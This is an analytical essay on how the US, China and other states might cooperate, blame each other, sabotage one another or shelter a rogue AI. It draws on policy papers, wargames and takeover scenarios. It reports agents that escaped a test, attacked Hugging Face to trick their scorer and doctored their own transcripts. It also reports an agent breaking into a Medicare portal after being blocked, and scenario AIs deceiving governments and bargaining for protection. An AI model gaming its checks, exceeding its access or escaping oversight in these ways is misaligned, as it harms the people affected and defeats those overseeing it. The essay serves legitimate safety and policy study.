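Neither government has published a detailed plan for a rogue AI that spreads across borders, although either may have a secret one. The nearest American equivalent is a set of plans for a "black"-level cyberattack, which could threaten the stability of the government, cripple critical infrastructure or put lives at risk. *The US has drawn up emergency plans for a catastrophic Level 5*, a post by seemorerocks, reproduces a Newsweek article about them. These plans should be somewhat useful, since a rogue AI would probably attack through computer networks.

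*AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024) examined the US federal government's ability to detect and respond to AI threats, including loss of control as one of three scenarios, and called for more preparation. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 told agencies to add AI to their existing procedures for cyber incidents. US states have gone further on reporting. California gives large developers 24 hours to report incidents that pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and New York will require reports of safety incidents within 72 hours from January 2027.

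Axios reported in October that executives at OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies were also working through scenarios for the aftermath of an AI catastrophe (reposted by Ya Libnan as *AI companies plot “the day after”*, 2026). Much of this planning concerns the political reaction and how to educate Congress. Some members of both parties support a compulsory kill switch for advanced AI, but experts doubt that anyone could turn off all AI systems. Tom's Hardware's *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout* mentions a startup that paused its testing after a kill switch failed to stop a rogue agent.

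China has more of a public framework, which Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2025) describe in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*. The National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. In April 2025 Xi Jinping called for AI monitoring, early warning and emergency response systems. That September the standards committee TC260 issued emergency guidelines for generative AI providers, with four levels of severity and the same four phases China uses for other disasters: prevention, early warning, response and recovery.

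The guidelines cover AI-generated cyberattacks and tampering with models, but Zhang and colleagues find that Chinese rules still deal mainly with harmful content and ordinary security problems. The researchers suggest that officials and compute providers jointly monitor data centres for signs of a rogue AI copying itself.

China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, also from September 2025, deals with loss of control more directly. It proposes "circuit breakers and one-click control" for extreme situations, according to Sheehan and Singer's *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (2025). The framework is not binding. It calls in places for countries to share information about AI threats, but Sheehan and Singer think it is meant mainly for Chinese ministries, companies and standards bodies. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging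 AI Risks* reports that an official of China's computer emergency team spoke of governance that "transcends borders", but that is far from a procedure two countries could follow at the same time in an emergency.

A minor case in early 2026 gives some idea of how Beijing might act. OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, spread quickly through Chinese technology companies and local governments. Central regulators soon restricted its use in state-owned enterprises and government agencies over data security concerns. Restricting a known product in organisations that take their orders is much easier than finding an AI that hides.

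On paper, China has the clearer chain of command and the United States has stricter reporting deadlines, at least in two important US states. Both countries rely on companies to notice the problem. Their plans would be easier to combine if they shared a definition of an incident and the same levels of severity.

### Leaving the work to the other side

A government that could clear the rogue AI from its territory might still prefer to wait. Suppose the AI runs on Chinese servers but mainly attacks American banks. The burden of shutting down the servers would fall on China, while most of the benefit would go to Americans. Some Chinese officials might also think that every week of disruption was slowing American AI companies. They could reason this way without wanting to protect the AI or profit from it. Washington would face the same temptation if an AI on American servers were attacking Chinese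 factories.

The choice can be put as a simple comparison. Let c be the cost of acting now, p the chance that the other side fails to stop the AI, and D the harm the waiting state would then suffer, including the cost of a later clean-up. Waiting looks cheaper if

c > pD

If acting costs $10 billion and the rival has a 10% chance of failing, a government that considers only its own losses will wait unless it expects those losses, D, to exceed $100 billion. But if the AI is on the waiting state's own chips, the rival may be unable to stop it completely, in which case the chance of failure, p, is close to 1.

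The reply is that delay lets the rogue AI grow, which raises both p and D. Suppose it starts outside China with 0.01 points of compute, or about 2,000 H100-equivalents, and doubles that every week. China, with ten points, starts with 1,000 times as much compute as the AI. After seven weeks the AI has 1.28 points and China has only about 8 times as much, even if the AI has not compromised a single Chinese computer. The weekly doubling is invented, but the early window that Gruetzemacher describes and Somani and colleagues' warning about late detection both suggest that it is easiest to act near the beginning.

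This reply is sound, but it may not persuade a government in time. The harm from a shutdown is immediate and certain, while D is a forecast about an AI that nobody fully understands. The AI could also encourage delay by leaving one country alone until it had dealt with the other. A government is more likely to act early if it decides, before knowing who the victim will be, that a confirmed rogue AI on its territory is reason enough for a shutdown.

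### When separate efforts are enough

Separate efforts work nearly as well as joint ones when a rogue AI is in one country, on chips that country's government can identify, and the government has its own reasons to remove it quickly. An escaped model so large that it can run only on a cluster of advanced chips would meet these conditions for its first days or weeks. Foreign help would then add little beyond a warning, and the incident channel might be enough for that. Separate efforts could also work well against an AI in both the United States and China if it was harming both and each could search its own data centres thoroughly.

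They are worth much less against many small copies spread across a dozen countries, some of which have no means of finding the copies. Lending those countries investigators and tools could make the difference between the 28% and the 89% in the earlier example. The two large powers could do this without a common command, and could even divide the countries between them.

Reconnecting is harder for each state to do alone. Washington and Beijing could clear their own networks without exchanging secrets, but before reconnecting, each would need some assurance that the other had finished. Otherwise the safest course for either would be to stay disconnected, even though the harm from doing so would grow every day.

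## Conflict: mistaken blame and deliberate sabotage between rivals

Open conflict between rival states would damage the defence far more than one of them staying disconnected, because a disconnected state leaves its rival free to deal with the rogue AI. If the United States and China used all their compute against each other, only the 17 points in other countries would remain, and the ratio against a rogue AI with one point would fall from 99:1 to 17:1. If each only held back half its compute, the ratio would be 58:1. Such a conflict could begin if one state blamed the other for something the rogue AI did, or deliberately attacked the other's AI projects.

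### Why a rogue AI's attack can look like a state's

Attributing an attack means establishing which machines it came from, what software ran on them, and who or what was in control, including whether a state ordered it. When the attackers are human hackers, each answer usually helps with the next, so investigators who trace a break-in to a Chinese military office have most of what they need. But if the attacker is a rogue AI, they could identify the machines and the software correctly and still blame the wrong party.

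If a rogue AI rents or breaks into servers in China, its traffic will come from China. The model may be Chinese too, because anyone can download the weights that Alibaba and DeepSeek publish. An American power company could then trace an attack to a Chinese model running on servers in China, even though nobody in China had ordered the attack or knew about it.

Suppose American officials think, before they have any evidence, that an attack by the Chinese government is four times as likely as an attack by a rogue AI running in China. They then trace the attack to Chinese servers. If a rogue AI would be just as likely as a Chinese intelligence agency to leave that trace, the odds are still four to one. The trace makes Russia and Iran less likely culprits, so officials may feel more certain than before, even though it doesn't help them tell whether Beijing or a rogue AI was responsible.

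A denial from Beijing would not settle whether it was responsible, because a guilty government would also deny the attack or claim that one of its AI systems had escaped. A government that had not ordered the attack could not easily prove that, and its denial might be sincere but wrong, since developers do not always know what their own agents are doing.

Attackers can also plant false evidence. In 2018, hackers disrupted the opening of the Winter Olympics in South Korea with malware containing traces that pointed to North Korea. The American and British governments later blamed Russian military intelligence. A rogue AI with two powerful opponents would have an obvious reason to make each blame the other for its attacks.

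### How long attribution took in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks, when agents built with them escaped the test environment and attacked Hugging Face. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that the main part of the attack began on 8 July and that the attack peaked on 11–13 July. Hugging Face wrote in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, that an autonomous AI system had carried out the whole attack, but that the company did not know which model the system used.

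Hugging Face used its own AI tools to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events in hours instead of days. The log showed what the attackers had done, but not whose agents they were. They had worked from many short-lived computing environments and kept moving their control servers between public services.

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, according to Forlini, but only as a customer asking whether the attack had affected its data. Two days later, an internal alert led OpenAI's staff to look into suspicious activity by their own agents. According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI asked Hugging Face on 20 July to cancel some stolen credentials it had found. Hugging Face replied that it had already done so, and OpenAI then realised that both companies were investigating the same incident.

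Attribution therefore took nine days from the start of the attack's most intense phase, and it depended on comparing private records from both sides. If asked on 17 July whether its agents were responsible, OpenAI would probably have sincerely denied it. Beijing could be in the same position with a Chinese company's agents. If it denied an attack and had to correct itself a week later, many American officials would assume the denial had been a lie.

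Finding out why the agents had attacked took longer still. OpenAI asked two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate, and gave them about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning. In their analysis, published on 26 August, the groups concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test's automated scorer worked so that they could trick it into accepting their answers. Nobody could have deduced that from Hugging Face's logs. The agents had also altered transcripts of their own actions to hide their cheating from the scorer. They were not trying to frame anyone, but the changes could have misled investigators who relied on those transcripts.

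The investigation also relied on a Chinese open-weight model, GLM-5.2, which Hugging Face ran on its own machines because commercial models had blocked its requests to analyse the attack. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* relays a Wall Street Journal report that this model helped Hugging Face end the attack. An outsider who saw only a Chinese model running on the company's servers that week might have mistaken it for the attacker.

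Attribution was much slower in Australia. On 18 June, an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicine broke into a statistics portal run by Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, after the portal blocked its request for some information. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that OpenAI found the break-in during a review it began after the Hugging Face attack. Without that attack, the break-in might never have been discovered.

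Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the delays from documents that the Australian government released on 23 November. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August but did not tell the government until 10 September, when it emailed an address meant for tips from the public. Staff saw the email almost 36 hours later, during a daily check of the inbox. The notification took nine days to reach the prime minister's office and the national cyber security authorities. By then, three months had passed since the break-in.

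Both cases are a poor guide to a crisis between rivals. OpenAI admitted responsibility, shared evidence and let outsiders read its agents' reasoning, but a Chinese company might not be free to do any of that for American investigators. Hugging Face had no quarrel with OpenAI, and Australia is an American ally, so neither had much reason to suspect a hostile act. The Medicare agent also did so little harm that nobody was in a hurry. An attack that blacked out a city would attract far more investigators, who might find the culprit sooner, but they would have to work while the public demanded an answer.

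### Whether governments would wait for evidence

The writer Robert Wright thinks governments might not wait for proof. In NonZero's *Trump and the AI rational actor problem*, he quotes Stella Biderman, who runs the AI research group EleutherAI, as saying that if a Chinese model had attacked Hugging Face, people would consider it "an act of cyberwarfare". Wright then imagines someone outside government using an AI agent to take down part of the American power grid. In this scenario, influential opponents of China blame Beijing on circumstantial evidence, and the president retaliates in kind. China hits back, and the exchange escalates to missiles.

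Wright does not expect this within the next year or two, but he thinks even a small chance of nuclear war justifies a serious effort to reduce it. In his scenario, a human gives the orders. If a rogue AI gave them instead, investigators would face the same uncertainty and would have nobody to arrest.

Shashank Joshi, the Washington bureau chief of *The Economist*, objected that the United States was unlikely to blame China wrongly for such an attack, and that even if it did, the evidence suggests that retaliation is usually limited and does not spiral. Somebody well known in AI policy, whom Wright does not name, also objected, telling him that if the grid failed and nobody knew whether China or a rogue AI was responsible, "we wouldn't jump to a conclusion".

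Wright answers that both replies assume a president who appoints honest and capable intelligence officials and then listens to them. He doubts that this describes Donald Trump, and cites a report that an administration official described him as in "revenge mode" during 11 days of bombing in Iran. He also thinks Xi Jinping has less freedom to act calmly than Americans assume, because Xi may sometimes feel obliged to satisfy nationalist opinion at home. Wright jokes that his theory about foreign policy experts' faith in rational leaders rests on two replies to a social media post.

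History mostly supports Joshi on retaliation. The United States imposed sanctions after North Korea hacked Sony Pictures in 2014, and it imposed sanctions and expelled ten diplomats after Russia's SolarWinds espionage campaign. A study led by Harding (2025) at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, found that American governments had treated most cyberattacks as natural disasters or crimes.

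US officials have suspected the wrong country before. In February 1998, while the United States was preparing for possible air strikes on Iraq, hackers broke into Pentagon computers, and some officials suspected the Iraqi government. Within weeks, investigators traced the break-ins to two teenagers in California and a young Israeli who had been helping them. Officials suspected a current enemy, as Wright would predict, but they waited for the evidence.

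This record comes from attacks that did limited physical damage, so it may not apply to a rogue AI that kills people and keeps attacking. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, Sulmeyer (2026) identifies three characteristics that have confined most known cyber operations to tactical uses, and expects AI to change all three, though not equally. Harding's team ran three wargames to test whether deaths would push American policymakers towards stronger responses, including military ones. In summarising the results, the team warns of dangerous confusion in the middle of such a crisis.

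A misread attack seems unlikely to lead quickly to war, but mistaken blame could weaken the defence long before anyone retaliated. American officials who thought China was probably responsible would stop sending it technical evidence, and they might dismiss a Chinese warning about the rogue AI as a trick. They would also want to keep more of their compute in reserve. The incident channel could help if officials were willing to ask questions through it before assigning blame, and to believe some of the answers.

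### Four exercises with an unknown attacker

RAND has tested how American officials might handle this uncertainty. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four two-hour exercises that began in spring 2025. The 50 participants, 17 of them current or former government officials and the rest analysts, played the senior members of the US National Security Council and had to recommend a course of action to the president.

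In the first half, a huge cyberattack hit self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. It killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and there were reports of similar attacks around the world. Nobody knew who was responsible. The second half was set a week later, when the players learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack, had spread worldwide and were taking over factories.

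The players wanted very different responses depending on whom they suspected, and China's role changed each time.

| Suspected attacker | Response the players favoured | Role for China |
|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war, and act forcefully to forestall Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait | Enemy |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | Desirable partner |
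| A rogue AI | Cooperate rapidly to lock down networks and stop the AI from spreading | Essential partner |

The players considered these responses mutually exclusive. A government can hardly mobilise against China around Taiwan while asking Chinese engineers to help clear the world's data centres. A wrong guess in either direction also loses time. If the government spends a week preparing for war with China when a rogue AI is responsible, the AI spreads in the meantime. If China was the attacker, a week of cooperation gives Beijing information about American defences.

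Players in every exercise therefore wanted the government to invest in faster attribution. They also looked for measures that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening critical infrastructure and military communications against attack, and isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised. These are all forms of separate defence, which gain time but do not bring in China's help.

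The players said that if they could not tell whether more attacks were coming, they would lean towards more aggressive responses and towards preventive action, even if it was disruptive. They wanted options for deterring China and other states from exploiting the crisis, and a back channel to Beijing for dealing with a rogue AI. These aims could conflict, because Beijing might mistake ships sent to deter China for the start of an attack.

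An important limitation of the exercises is that the organisers supplied the correct answer after a week. A week is close to the nine days in the Hugging Face case but much shorter than the months in the Medicare case. Nobody had to persuade a sceptical president that the answer was right, and nobody played the Chinese government. The exercises are better evidence of what American officials would want to know than of what the two governments would do.

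Outside the exercises, people can see a Chinese threat even in an American accident. CSIS's *Red Kraken* treats OpenAI's admission about Hugging Face and a speech by Xi on AI as two signs of a new age of cyber strategy. It describes an exercise in July with members of two congressional committees, one devoted to competition with the Chinese Communist Party. Preparing for Chinese hackers is reasonable, but people who have just practised doing so may be quicker to suspect them.

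### Sabotage as a means of deterrence

A government could also attack its rival's AI projects in the full knowledge of what it was doing. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, argue that states will threaten to do this, and that the threat could keep the peace. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They call the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age. The argument has four steps:

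1. A state that builds and controls a superintelligence could gain a "strategic monopoly", meaning complete dominance even over rivals with nuclear weapons.
2. The project endangers those rivals whether or not it keeps control of the AI. If it does, the state can dominate them, and if it does not, the AI threatens everyone.
3. Rivals can disable the project, because large AI projects are easy to sabotage and hard to protect.
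4. They will do so before it is too late. Each state expects this, so none makes an open bid for dominance.

The second step makes a rival's loss of control a reason to strike in its own right. China might sabotage an American project it considered reckless, even if it was sure the Americans had no hostile intentions. The authors are most worried about an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all the research needed to build their successors. They believe that if people ran one at full speed with today's safeguards, they would be highly likely to lose control of it.

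Hendrycks and his co-authors also expect competition to make governments accept dangers they would otherwise refuse. Before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton set three in a million as the highest acceptable chance of igniting the atmosphere. They fear that officials in an AI race might accept a 10% or higher chance of losing control if the alternative was falling behind.

The third step depends on how many ways there are to disrupt a project. A rival might start with espionage, then turn to covert sabotage, with insiders tampering with training data or hackers making chips fail more often. It could then escalate to open cyberattacks on data centres or their power plants, then to physical attacks on the same sites, and finally to threats against targets unconnected with AI. According to the paper, physical attacks are probably unnecessary. Burying a data centre would give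 it some protection from missiles, but construction could take three to five times as long, and the site would still be vulnerable to insiders and hackers.

"Superintelligence Strategy" argues that MAIM is unlikely to stay stable without effort. It recommends that states make clear which actions would provoke which response, build large data centres far from cities, and let rivals inspect them, possibly with AI systems that check compliance without revealing secrets. The inspections should distinguish dangerous projects from data centres that only serve consumers.

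Other work supports the prediction that states will turn to sabotage, but not the hope that this leads to stability. RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* treats the race between the United States and China as a prisoner's dilemma. Economic growth is highest if both cooperate, but each does better by sabotaging the other, whatever the other does, so both do it. Repeated rounds, which can make cooperation easier in such games, made the competition worse in this model, as did the prospect of "wonder weapons" and of preemptive strikes.

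Human players have behaved similarly. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) describes a role-playing game in which teams act as governments and technology companies. Government teams that thought they were losing the race sometimes used military force to stop the leader from deploying a transformative AI.

### Objections to MAIM

One objection is that a rival may not know when to act, because AI progress is gradual, a dangerous training run can look much like an ordinary one from outside, and an important discovery may fit in a few pages of code. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that AI companies are currently easy to spy on, and that the threat of sabotage gives each state leverage to demand inspections. Inspections would work best if governments agreed on them before a crisis, because a state that has lost control of an AI has strong reasons to hide it and would probably be least willing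 to admit inspectors then.

Critics also doubt that a state would carry out the threat against a nuclear power. According to the proposal, covert cyberattacks would usually be enough, and some would cause little diplomatic trouble because training runs often go wrong anyway, which hides the sabotage. But deterrence requires the target to know that sabotage will follow if it crosses a line, and the proposal also requires that no act of sabotage be open to misreading. An attack that looks like an ordinary fault is hard to reconcile with either requirement.

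A rogue AI that stole model weights, corrupted a training run or disabled a cooling system would be doing what a rival's secret services are expected to do under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). The more each government prepared for this kind of sabotage, the more readily it would blame its rival. A state that had sabotaged a project could also plausibly blame an escaped AI.

Sabotage might even help to create a rogue AI. The authors suggest that saboteurs could poison training data or corrupt a model's weights. They expect this to produce a disappointing model, but it might produce one that is as capable as its developers intended and less inclined to obey them. They also suggest stealing the weights, which would give a dangerous model a second place to escape from.

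The nuclear precedent is less reassuring than it may seem. The paper compares agreements not to fortify data centres with the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, which limited American and Soviet defences so that each side remained vulnerable. The United States withdrew from that treaty in 2002. A state that thought superintelligence was within reach would have a much stronger motive to withdraw from an agreement on data centres.

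### How much delay a strike would buy

Even a state willing to bomb its rival's data centres might not gain much time. A quantitative model from 2026 estimates how long such attacks would delay American or Chinese progress towards superintelligence. It sets a target for "effective compute", the physical computing power used to train an AI model multiplied by gains in software efficiency. It then forecasts each country's compute, with China's share of the world total falling from about 14% to 9% by the time of the strike, and assumes that more compute also speeds up software improvements. Finally, it removes the compute a strike would destroy and measures how much later the country reaches the target.

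| What the attacker destroys | Result in the model |
|---|---|
| 50–90% of existing compute, in a single strike | Very little delay |
| Leading chip factories only | Nearly ten times the peak delay, but only if the strike comes early |
| Existing compute and chip factories together | Not much more delay at the peak, but later strikes still work |
| Both, followed by 90% of new compute every month | By far the longest delay |

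Destroying existing chips achieves little because countries add new ones so fast. Suppose a country has 100 units of compute and its total is growing by a factor of 3.3 a year, the worldwide rate mentioned earlier. If a strike destroys 90 units but new chips still arrive on schedule, the country is back to 100 within six to seven months.

The country can also make better use of its surviving compute. In the model, the government may give nine-tenths of it to the country's leading AI company, which uses its whole share for research. This almost cancels the effect of a combined strike on data centres and factories. After some of the smaller strikes, the leading company ends up with more compute than it would have had without the attack. No attack during the final year before superintelligence delayed its arrival by more than three years in any scenario.

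Even this would require an attacker to destroy several dozen sites on the territory of a nuclear power. That would be very hard for the United States and almost impossible for China, which would have more targets to hit and is less able to use force far from home. China also depends on imported Nvidia chips, so destroying the factories that make them would damage its own AI industry.

These figures depend on uncertain forecasts about AI research. The model also assumes that the victim keeps building data centres on schedule. Private investors might refuse to pay for buildings that a foreign air force had just shown it could destroy, which would lengthen the delay. But the victim might hide its most advanced projects in fortified sites under military control, where outside safety researchers would have less influence. A strike meant to prevent a loss of control could therefore postpone the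 danger by a year or two and make it worse. The strike would also weaken the defence against any rogue AI already at large, because the victim would have moved most of its surviving compute to research.

### Whether a strike could count as defence

MAIM is mostly about stopping a project before it produces an AI that nobody can control. *Superintelligence Strategy*, the paper that proposes MAIM, warns that once a single powerful system is loose, people may never regain control. But suppose a rogue AI has already taken over some American data centres, and China attacks them. By the simplest test, the attack helps the defence if it destroys a larger fraction of the rogue AI's compute than of the defenders', because that raises the compute ratio.

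In the earlier case, the rogue AI has seized 10 American points and the defenders hold the other 90, a ratio of 9 to 1. If Chinese missiles destroy 8 of the rogue AI's points and 12 legitimate American points nearby, the defenders have 78 points against 2. The ratio rises to 39 to 1, so by this measure the strike is a great success.

If the United States retaliates and the two countries use all their compute against each other, only the other countries' 18 points are left to fight the rogue AI's 2, and the ratio is 9 to 1 again. If China had bad intelligence and missed the rogue AI, the ratio is 18 to 10, or less than 2 to 1. The gain may also be temporary, because a rogue AI that doubled its compute every week would regain its 8 lost points in little more than two weeks, and a war between the United States and China would probably last longer.

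An uninvited Chinese strike on American data centres makes sense as defence only in rather special circumstances. The rogue AI would have to be concentrated at a known site, with few copies elsewhere, and the Americans would have to be unable to shut it down in time, which is possible given the legal obstacles to cutting off a data centre's power. American officials would also have to accept China's explanation. They would know that the missiles were Chinese, but they might have only Beijing's word that a rogue AI was the target. The same data centres might well house the leading American AI project, which China would have had a motive to destroy anyway.

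A cyberattack that deleted the rogue AI and left everything else intact would be easier to justify, particularly if China announced it at once and handed over its evidence. It would still involve breaking into American computers, and the Americans would want to know what else the intruders had copied or changed. If there was time to ask permission, the Americans could switch off the site themselves or let Chinese specialists help, which would make the attack unnecessary. China would then contribute more to the defence by sharing where the AI was running than by using its missiles.

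## Shelter: whether a rogue AI could live under one state's protection

A rogue AI has shelter when it keeps running on compute in a state that cannot find it, will not remove it or protects it. Shelter harms the defence more than neutrality does, and how much more depends on what the state's government knows and wants. For example, a tip from Beijing about where a rogue AI was running in the United States would achieve little if the American government wanted the AI to stay there.

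### Four kinds of shelter

The government may not know that the AI is there. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, described one version of this in 2022 in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, on his blog Cold Takes. A company believes its AI systems are making money for it, when they are really using its servers as a base. The company still owns those servers but no longer controls them, so they are no longer legitimate compute. The rest of the country's chips are unaffected.

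A government that knows about the AI may prefer to leave it alone, perhaps because it mostly harms somebody else. This goes further than putting off a costly shutdown in the hope that a rival will do the work. The country's other chips remain legitimate, but the government is unlikely to commit them to the defence.

In a bargain, the government gives the AI chips, electricity or protection and gets something in return. The chips are legitimate by the usual test, since a recognised government controls them and chose to lend them. But the rogue AI uses them, so they belong on its side of the ratio.

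Finally, a government may run the AI itself and wrongly believe that the AI obeys it. The government would then report its chips as legitimate in good faith, and might offer them for joint defence. If China ran such an AI on all its compute, officials could calculate a ratio of legitimate to rogue compute of 99 to 1 when the real one was about 8 to 1.

| Kind of shelter | Are the chips the AI uses still legitimate? | What the state's other chips do |
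|---|---|---|
| The government does not know | No, because their owner has lost control | Remain available for the defence |
| The government tolerates the AI | No, because nobody entitled to the chips directs them | Probably stand idle |
| The government makes a bargain | Formally yes, but they work for the rogue AI | May protect the AI |
| The government wrongly believes it is in charge | Only in appearance | Are at risk if the same AI manages them |

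Other governments may find it hard to tell whether a state knows it is sheltering a rogue AI. In 2011 American forces killed Osama bin Laden in a house less than a mile from Pakistan's military academy. Pakistan's government said it had not known he was there, and many Americans did not believe it.

Whether a state knows about a rogue AI on its territory matters in law. In the Corfu Channel case of 1949, the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible for mines in its waters that had killed 44 British sailors. The court never established who laid the mines, but it found that Albania must have known about them, and that a state may not knowingly let others use its territory to harm another state. By that standard, a government that tolerates a rogue AI is at fault, but one that doesn't know it is there may not be.

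### What the AI could offer

The fullest argument that a government would shelter a rogue AI knowingly comes from Carl Shulman, a researcher on AI risk, in Dwarkesh Patel's *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*, a podcast interview from June 2023. It needs three premises:

- The AI has something that the state wants.
- The state expects to stay in control of the AI, or expects something worse if its rival wins.
- The rival cannot remove the AI without risking war.

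Shulman argues that if the great powers are too suspicious of each other to take precautions together, countries behind the frontier may give a great deal for access to the most advanced AI. An AI that has copied its own weights out of its developer's servers can trade that access. It might approach a country with few friends, such as North Korea, or a great power such as China or Russia, and offer the technology to catch up in exchange for workers and for server farms that it would control. Shulman thinks the knowledge inside such an AI might be worth "as much as the planet".

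An AI from a leading American company could bring China more than general research. It would be an example of the technology China was trying to match, and it might also be an excellent hacker and know the weak points of American networks it had worked on. In AI 2027, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in 2025, fictional American officials fear that a rogue AI might escape and "ally with a foreign adversary for protection", and none of them is sure how to prevent it.

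The offer is worth less to a state that already has strong AI. In AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), another scenario from Kokotajlo's organisation, the United States and China can reject the rogue AI because they have good models of their own. The AI therefore publishes its weights and contacts leaders in several dozen other countries. It tells them that the United States shut it down for refusing to serve American dominance, and that they can watch everything it does and switch it off at any time. It also tells some leaders about the personal political advantages. More than a dozen governments, including those of Russia, India and Brazil, start using it, cautiously at first and for unimportant tasks.

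One objection is that the AI would endanger its host too. Patel told Shulman that he wondered what government would be stupid enough to help an AI build robot armies, and hoped that even China or Russia would refuse such a "faustian bargain". Shulman agreed that every major power has an interest in AI not overthrowing its government, but he answered that the AI would have persuasive arguments. It could claim that it was not hostile, that it would give up little by treating its hosts well, and that some other government would accept if this one refused. It could also threaten the country, or its leader personally.

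Of these arguments, the appeal to competitors seems the most likely to work, because governments and companies already use it to justify taking risks in AI development. The personal threats and favours are a separate problem, because a leader's interests can differ from the country's. A ruler who expects military defeat or a coup within months has much less to lose from the bargain than the population does.

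### Promises that neither side can enforce

An AI might promise to treat its host well once it no longer needs the host's protection. The government cannot take the AI to court if it breaks that promise, and by then the AI may be too strong to punish. No test can show in advance how an AI will behave when it is more powerful than its host. Shulman admitted that trust would be a problem, and said the AI's promises might be true but would be hard to check. He suggested that the AI could start by offering things whose benefits are immediate and easy to verify. For example, engineers can test a better chip design within weeks.

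The AI has a similar problem, because a government that has received everything it wanted can switch off the servers and keep the research. The AI would therefore do better to deliver its help in instalments and hold back the most valuable parts. This could keep the exchange stable for a while, because each side would expect more from the other. But every instalment that the government builds into its army or economy makes the AI harder to remove.

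Shulman draws a comparison with the Spanish conquest of Mexico, where most of the fighters who overthrew the Aztec empire were local people with grievances against it. They allied with a small force that had better weapons, and Spain gradually subjugated them as well. The precedent is a little less bleak than he makes it sound, because the Tlaxcalans, Spain's most important allies, kept some privileges for generations, though they did not regain their independence.

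A government's decision can be put as a rough sum. Let q be the chance that it keeps control of the AI, G its gain if it does, and H the harm if it does not. Let V be the loss it expects from its rival's victory if it refuses the bargain, and A the expected cost of exposure and attack. The bargain looks worthwhile if

qG + V > (1 − q)H + A

Suppose H is 100, G is 20 and A is 10. A government with nothing to fear from its rival (V is zero) would have to be about 92% sure of keeping control to accept the bargain. If it expected a loss of 50 from the rival's victory, it would accept at anything above 50%. The example shows how fear of a rival can make a very bad gamble look acceptable, though the numbers are invented and the calculation favours the bargain by assuming that it removes all danger from the rival.

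Officials would also know very little about q. If they relied on the AI for advice, it would have a stronger interest than anyone else in a high estimate.

### Whether a rival would dare to remove it

Karnofsky imagines rogue AIs with a "headquarters", a property where they can safely run servers and build equipment. The AIs might get it through human allies or a deal with a government. Once the headquarters had enough weapons and allies, other countries would hesitate to attack it, just as they hesitate to attack many fairly small countries today. Those countries might also disagree about whether an attack was necessary, because it could be clear that the AIs were gathering resources and behaving unethically but much less clear how dangerous they were.

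Shulman adds that the AI could quickly strengthen its host's armed forces. Better software could improve the aim of existing missiles and help to find an enemy's nuclear submarines, without waiting for new factories. An AI that had developed a biological weapon capable of killing most people would have a deterrent of its own. Patel suggests that governments would still fight, since losing most of the population would be better than losing all power to the AI. Shulman replies that leaders would be comparing certain death now with a promise that might be true.

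But a host that is exposed early invites attack before it has gained any of that strength. A state ready to sabotage a rival's AI project, as in the MAIM proposal, would have even more reason to sabotage a rogue AI's refuge. In 2001 the Taliban government of Afghanistan refused to hand over bin Laden after the 11 September attacks. The United States began bombing within a month, and the Taliban lost Kabul in November.

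This makes the bargain hard for a weak state. It has the most to gain from an AI that could make it strong, but it cannot protect the AI in the meantime, and it has few chips to offer. A great power can protect the AI with the nuclear weapons it already has. It is also more likely to have good AI of its own, so it needs the bargain less, though it might want the bargain badly if it believed it was losing the AI race.

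North Korea, Barak's example of a weak outcast, is an exception because its nuclear weapons and its treaty with China already deter an attack. It has too few chips to affect the ratio, but a rogue AI could run on computers elsewhere and still benefit from territory that no foreign government dared to attack.

### The state that is wrong about who is in charge

A state could shelter a rogue AI without making a bargain with it, if the state thinks it has stolen a useful tool. Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher, describes this in his 2025 story *How AI Takeover Might Happen in Two Years*. A misaligned American model lets an Israeli spy take a copy. Within months the model is running in data centres in Israel, China and Russia, where it waits and earns its hosts' trust. A copy also gets onto the internet from a Russian server and eventually gathers the equivalent of 10,000 H100s. That would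 have been about 0.05% of the world's compute at the end of 2025, so nearly all the model's computing power is in data centres that governments believe they control. Clymer calls the story his worst nightmare and says it is not a prediction.

In the 2026 scenario by the AI Futures Project, the deception depends on rivalry. Chinese agents steal the rogue AI, which secretly allies with the leading Chinese model. When American tests suggest that the AI is misaligned, the Chinese model encourages its users to doubt the results. Many of China's leaders find it easy to believe that the Americans condemned the AI for refusing to serve them. The leaders freeze the stolen copies but keep using the Chinese model that has been working with the rogue AI.

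AI 2027 takes this idea furthest in its "race" ending. By 2029 the United States and China both have large arsenals designed by AI, and each relies on a superintelligent system that does not share its people's goals. These systems help the two governments negotiate an apparent peace agreement that is really a compromise between the AIs. The AIs design a joint successor, Consensus-1, which inherits the distorted goals of both and in 2030 releases biological weapons that kill nearly everyone. Until the end, both governments would have reported nearly all their chips as legitimate, although very little of that computing power was still working for people.

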